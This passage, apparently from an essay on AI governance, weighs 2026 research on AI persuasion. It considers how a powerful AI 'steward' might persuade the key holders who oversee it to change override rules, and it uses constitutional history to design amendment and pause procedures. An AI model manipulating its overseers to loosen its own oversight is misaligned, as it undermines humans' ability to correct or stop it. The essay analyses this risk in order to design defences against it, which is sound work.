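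*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

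| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Most of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation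 by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The second project found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A broader measure of attitudes did show a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support for the same proposal by 21 points.

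The chatbot had few chances to pursue its hidden campaign on basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Users who did see it changed their views only slightly. They were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

A steward that briefed the holders on its own oversight would have many opportunities to influence them, so its position would be closer to that of the open conversation. Suppose an amendment needs six of nine votes and each holder independently has a 50% chance of supporting it. The amendment then passes 25% of the time. If the steward raises each holder's chance by 1 percentage point, the amendment passes 27% of the time. If the steward raises each chance by 21 points, it passes 75% of the time.

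Nobody has shown that key holders would change their views that much. The participants in both projects were members of the public who were paid to take part and answered alone. Holders would have staff, rival advisers and colleagues to argue with, and they would know that the steward had a stake in the answer. But if an adviser had been right for years, holders might trust it more than a participant trusts a stranger.

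Neither project tested years of open persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a steward could repeat its arguments for decades. It would also be far more capable than the models in these experiments.

The results suggest some precautions. The holders could limit the length of the steward's advice about its own oversight, publish that advice, and have people or a different AI argue the other side. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by auditing what a chatbot tells people. Auditors could similarly check whether the steward gives different holders different accounts. But a short, accurate and consistent briefing can still mislead by leaving something out, and the holders may not know enough to notice.

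### Making a change take longer

Requiring two votes with an election between them gives voters a chance to remove the people who proposed a bad amendment. El Salvador used to require one legislature to approve an amendment by simple majority and the next to ratify it by two-thirds.

On April 29, 2024, El Salvador's outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature both approve and ratify constitutional amendments. Its successor, which voters had already elected in February, ratified the change in January 2025, so there was no election between the two votes. Ratification within one legislature would now take three-quarters of the members, or 45 of 60 (Dinero, *Amendments to the constitution approved in a single legislative period*). One supporter described this as "adding one more lock" (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative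 efficiency*, 2024).

The governing party and its allies could easily meet the higher threshold. On July 31, 2025, the legislature approved and ratified unlimited presidential re-election in under four hours, by 57 votes to three. A rule for override keys should therefore require an election between the first vote and the second, and it should not let a larger majority skip that election. Even then, a faction that stays popular will win both votes.

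A delay between the final vote and the date the change takes effect gives investigators time to find bribery or forged signatures. It also makes the change less useful to the people voting for it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a law that changes the salaries of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election.

Holders who are about to lose power can misuse a delay. In early 1801, after losing the presidency and Congress, the Federalists created 16 federal judgeships and filled them before they left office. The next Congress abolished the posts, but new holders could not undo an act like dissolving a steward.

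Another safeguard is to require the consent of both old and new holders, as TUF does for lists of keys. This does little against packing, because the new members would consent. The safeguard would work better if an amendment also had to reach the threshold among the holders of five years earlier. South Africa's government would have failed that test in 1956. However, a state that had rightly lost its seat would keep some power over amendments for another five years.

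Founders could also limit how much one amendment may change. California voters can use a ballot initiative to amend the state constitution, but not to revise its basic plan. The state's supreme court relied on this distinction in 1990 to strike down part of an initiative that would have taken away much of the court's power to interpret defendants' rights.

A patient faction can get around a limit on the size of each amendment by making several small ones. A 1939 constitution let the Salvadoran dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez extend his rule "on this one occasion only", and in 1944 he amended it to extend his rule again. A size limit therefore needs a minimum interval between amendments, which also slows down justified changes.

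### Certifiers and rules that nobody may change

An outside body could certify that an amendment followed the rules before the steward applied it. South Africa did this when apartheid ended. The parties negotiating the transition agreed on 34 principles, and an elected assembly then wrote a constitution that had to follow them. In September 1996 the new Constitutional Court refused to certify the text, partly because it gave the provinces too little power. The court certified a revised version in December.

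Certification protects an allocation only while the certifiers are independent. El Salvador's legislature replaced its judges in a day, and South Africa's government added judges in 1955, so the rules for choosing certifiers need the same protection as the rules for choosing key holders. The steward could check signatures and arithmetic, but it should not be the only certifier of a change to its own oversight.

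Some constitutions also contain provisions that no majority can amend. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The bill got its two-thirds majority after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution now bars amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' basic role in making laws. It leaves the details open to amendment, so Germany has been able to change how the states share power with the federal government.

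India's Supreme Court created a similar limit by interpretation. In 1973 it ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". Two years later, it used the doctrine to strike down part of an amendment that barred courts from reviewing Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election. Parliament responded with an amendment declaring its amending power unlimited, and the court struck that down in 1980.

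The judges decide what belongs to the basic structure, which gives them power of their own. In 2015, India's Supreme Court preserved the senior judges' control over judicial appointments on the ground that judicial independence was part of that structure.

An unamendable clause in El Salvador's constitution banned changes to the rules on presidential succession. The 2024 amendment left the ban in place, but the legislature later changed the rules anyway. A steward might have enforced the ban. But it would also enforce a bad unamendable rule, so founders should probably use such rules only to preserve the override and the power of amendment. Even these rules would prevent later generations from giving up the override if they wanted to.

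### A worked amendment rule

Suppose three blocs of states elect three key holders each. Terms last nine years, with one election a year that rotates among the blocs. An override needs six of the nine votes. The founders adopt this rule:

1. An amendment is any change to the seats, the thresholds, the way anyone chooses holders or certifiers, or this rule.
2. Six holders must approve it, and six must approve the same text three years later, after elections for three seats.
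3. It may add, remove or move only one seat, or change one threshold by one vote. The holders cannot begin another until it takes effect.
4. Nine judges, three from each bloc, check the procedure, and seven must certify it.
5. It takes effect a year after the second vote.
6. No amendment may abolish the power to pause the steward or to amend the allocation, or require more than three-quarters of the holders to use either power.

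| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Five holders try to add seats for their allies | Fails, because adding a seat takes six votes |
| A movement wins six seats during a wave of support | Fails unless it still has six votes three years later |
| The steward talks six holders into a change | Fails unless six holders still agree three years later |
| Two blocs ally to take the third bloc's seats | Can take one seat every four years |
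| A fast-growing bloc seeks seats from the other two | Fails if the other two vote against it |
| All nine want a pause to need five votes instead of six | Takes four years |

The second vote is a weaker barrier than it may look. If the movement holds exactly six seats, including two of the three up for election, it must win at least two of the three contests to keep six. With even odds in each, it has a 50% chance of doing so.

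The two blocs are harder to stop, because their voters may support the plan at every election. They have the six votes they need, and after 12 years the third bloc would have no seats. The certifiers offer some protection, because seven of the nine judges must agree and the two blocs supply only six. But honest judges would have to certify a seizure that followed the procedure. The third bloc's judges could save its seats only by abusing their role, and they could block a fair amendment in the same way.

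The rule also fails the growing bloc. In the earlier population example, one bloc had 63% of the people after fifty years, which would entitle it to about six of the nine seats. But it has only three votes for that change, and the other two blocs have six against. The rule therefore blocks a fair reform, even though it allows a seizure backed by six votes.

Giving each bloc a veto over the loss of its own seats would prevent the seizure, but it would also let a shrinking bloc keep its seats forever. A better remedy is a formula that reallocates seats automatically after each census, so that routine population changes require no amendment. The two large blocs could then take a seat from the third only by first amending the formula. The founders could require eight votes for that, so that any two holders could block a change that would hurt the third bloc.

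Those two holders could also block a justified change to the formula. If the formula counted only biological humans and people later concluded that digital minds deserved a vote, the two holders could keep digital minds out for as long as they and their successors held their seats.

The amendment process is too slow for the case in the last row of the table. If the holders discovered that the steward was dangerous and only five of them were willing to pause it, they could not safely wait four years for a lower threshold. The founders could let the holders lower the threshold for a pause after a single vote, but a hostile group could then use repeated pauses to force concessions from people who depended on the steward. A safer design would set a low threshold for short pauses from the start and limit how often the same holders could order one.
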